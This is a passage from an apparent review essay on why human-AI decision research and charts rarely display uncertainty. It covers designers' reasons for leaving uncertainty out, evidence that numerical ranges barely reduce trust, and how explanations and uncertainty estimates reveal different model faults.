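Poor calibration is a good reason to leave confidence scores out of a product, but a weaker reason to leave them out of an experiment. Most experiments in Lai and colleagues' survey did not depend on a deep network. More papers used simpler models than deep networks, and 11 used no model because the researchers made up the AI's output. Those researchers could have made up well-calibrated scores too, as Li and colleagues later did for one of their groups. Post hoc explanations have a similar defect, in that they can misdescribe the model, but researchers tested them anyway.

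### The belief that people can't use probabilities

The best evidence on why people leave out uncertainty comes from those who make charts. *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (Hullman, 2019) examined 612 charts that leading news, research and statistical organisations published online in February 2019. Of these, 449 presented data from which readers were meant to draw inferences, and only 14 of those showed any uncertainty.

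Hullman then surveyed 90 people who regularly made charts for others and interviewed 13 influential designers. Three quarters of the survey respondents had shown uncertainty in the past year, but over a third had done so in at most a tenth of their charts. Nearly half had planned or tried to show it in a chart and then left it out. The most common reasons were:

| Reason for leaving uncertainty out | Respondents (of 85) |
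|---|---|
| They did not want to confuse or overwhelm viewers | 53 |
| They did not have the information | 40 |
| They did not know how to calculate it | 22 |
| They did not want the data to seem questionable | 15 |

Respondents could give more than one reason. Some reasons concerned cost. For example, one interviewee's client would not pay for the time needed to explain uncertainty properly. Another interviewee worried about "uncertainty about uncertainty", since the interval a designer publishes can itself be wrong.

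These reasons apply to charts, and Hullman did not ask researchers why they had or had not run an experiment. She recruited respondents on Twitter and warns that people who care about uncertainty were probably more likely to reply. Rare displays give researchers fewer systems to study, but this did not deter researchers in data visualisation. *Maybe, Maybe Not* (2023) reports that uncertainty display counts as one of the top research problems in that field.

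The ward managers who misread their prediction intervals show that the worry about confusing people has some basis. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* attributes part of the difficulty to differences in statistical literacy. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its uncertainty as a frequency, such as 8 times out of 10. The quality of their decisions varied with their age and familiarity with statistics.

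People can also improve with practice. *Communicating Uncertainty and Risk in Air Quality Maps* (2020) describes experiments in which participants used a display of possible arrival times to decide when to go to a bus stop, then saw when the bus came. Most made better decisions as the trials went on, perhaps because they saw the result at once. People can benefit from a probability without fully understanding it. The students in LeClerc's road-salting game did better when they were given one, even though hardly any of them knew the right threshold.

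This worry applies equally to explanations, but designers and researchers have been less wary of them. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's income experiment, for example, people probably misread the bar chart used as an explanation.

### The fear of losing trust

Fifteen of Hullman's respondents did not want their data to seem questionable, and this concern came up in nearly every interview. One journalist joked of uncertainty that "we only show it when we want to conclude the opposite". Hullman used the interviews to build a model of how designers justify leaving uncertainty out. In this model, designers see a chart as a way to deliver a message. They believe that careful analysis has already established the message, and that viewers trust the analysis without seeing it. They therefore see an interval as a weakness that invites questions.

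The Winton Centre found that giving a numerical range barely affects trust, which suggests that the fear is mostly misplaced, at least for numbers. Anne Marthe van der Bles and others published the first of these experiments in 2020. The result held for wide and narrow ranges, in news reports and medical information, and even on a contested topic such as immigration. Error bars and shaded bands on graphs did not reduce trust either. Later experiments on COVID-19 statistics in 12 countries gave similar results, as did the meta-analysis by Dries and colleagues.

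Vague verbal statements were the exception, since they could lower trust. Yet Hullman cites earlier research in which experts preferred to express uncertainty in words because they feared people would misinterpret a number, while the people who used their reports preferred numbers. Experts who use words may therefore be choosing the form most likely to lower trust in them.

The experiments did not test one version of the fear. A survey respondent told Hullman that politicians would reject charts with uncertainty because other analysts never showed it, which made charts that included it look less valid. In the Winton Centre's first experiments, each participant saw only one statement. Someone who compares an honest range from one analyst with a single number from another might still prefer the single number. If so, each analyst has a reason to hide uncertainty, even though all of them could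 disclose it together with little harm.

Trust in an AI's prediction also differs from trust in a statistics office, because a doctor should trust an uncertain prediction less. A fall in trust can therefore mean that the uncertainty display is working. Trust can also rise when uncertainty is shown. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports an experiment in which nine doctors made 270 assessments of an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. With uncertainty displayed, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and a typical review took about 39 seconds instead of 45. These results should reassure a company that fears losing customers, but they don't show that the doctors became better at spotting bad outlines. Trusting the AI more and reviewing its outlines faster could make them worse at it.

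### What explanations can do that uncertainty can't

Some of the imbalance may be justified, because people need explanations for more than making accurate decisions. Suppose a lender's model gives everyone in one postcode a 20 per cent risk of default, and 20 in every 100 of them do default, so the probability is perfectly calibrated. A refused applicant still can't learn from it that her postcode counted against her, so she can't argue that the lender should have ignored it. The table compares what a faithful explanation and a sound uncertainty estimate could reveal about different faults.

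| Fault | Feature attribution | Uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity | Can show that postcode mattered | Can look normal |
| The applicant's file lists a missed payment that she made | Can show which entry to dispute | Can look normal |
| The training data included few young patients | Can look normal | Can be high for young patients |
| The input is unlike anything in the training data | Can look normal | Can be high |

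The first two faults support the case for explanations. The third comes from Bhatt and colleagues, who imagine a model for diagnosing breast cancer that learns mostly from older women, who get the disease more often, and makes more errors on younger women. Uncertainty therefore has some use in fairness, but it can't reveal that a confident model relies on something it should ignore.

An explanation can also serve such a purpose without affecting the usual measures. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with an AI, and with an AI plus explanations about fairness. They agreed with the AI in 59 per cent of cases without the explanations and 57 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their confidence did not change significantly either. If the explanations made the decisions fairer, as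 the title claims, an experiment that measured only agreement and confidence would not have shown it.

These purposes justify a large literature on explanations, but they only partly account for the gap in Lai and colleagues' survey. The survey included only studies of people making decisions, which left out studies of debugging and of model developers. Some of the included studies measured whether the AI seemed fair, but accuracy was the most common objective measure. The variety of explanations is a better justification for the imbalance, since a finding about heat maps may not apply to counterfactuals and each type needs its own experiments. But uncertainty displays also vary. Intervals, prediction sets and confidence scores pose different problems for the reader, and 12 of the survey's 14 papers on uncertainty used confidence scores.
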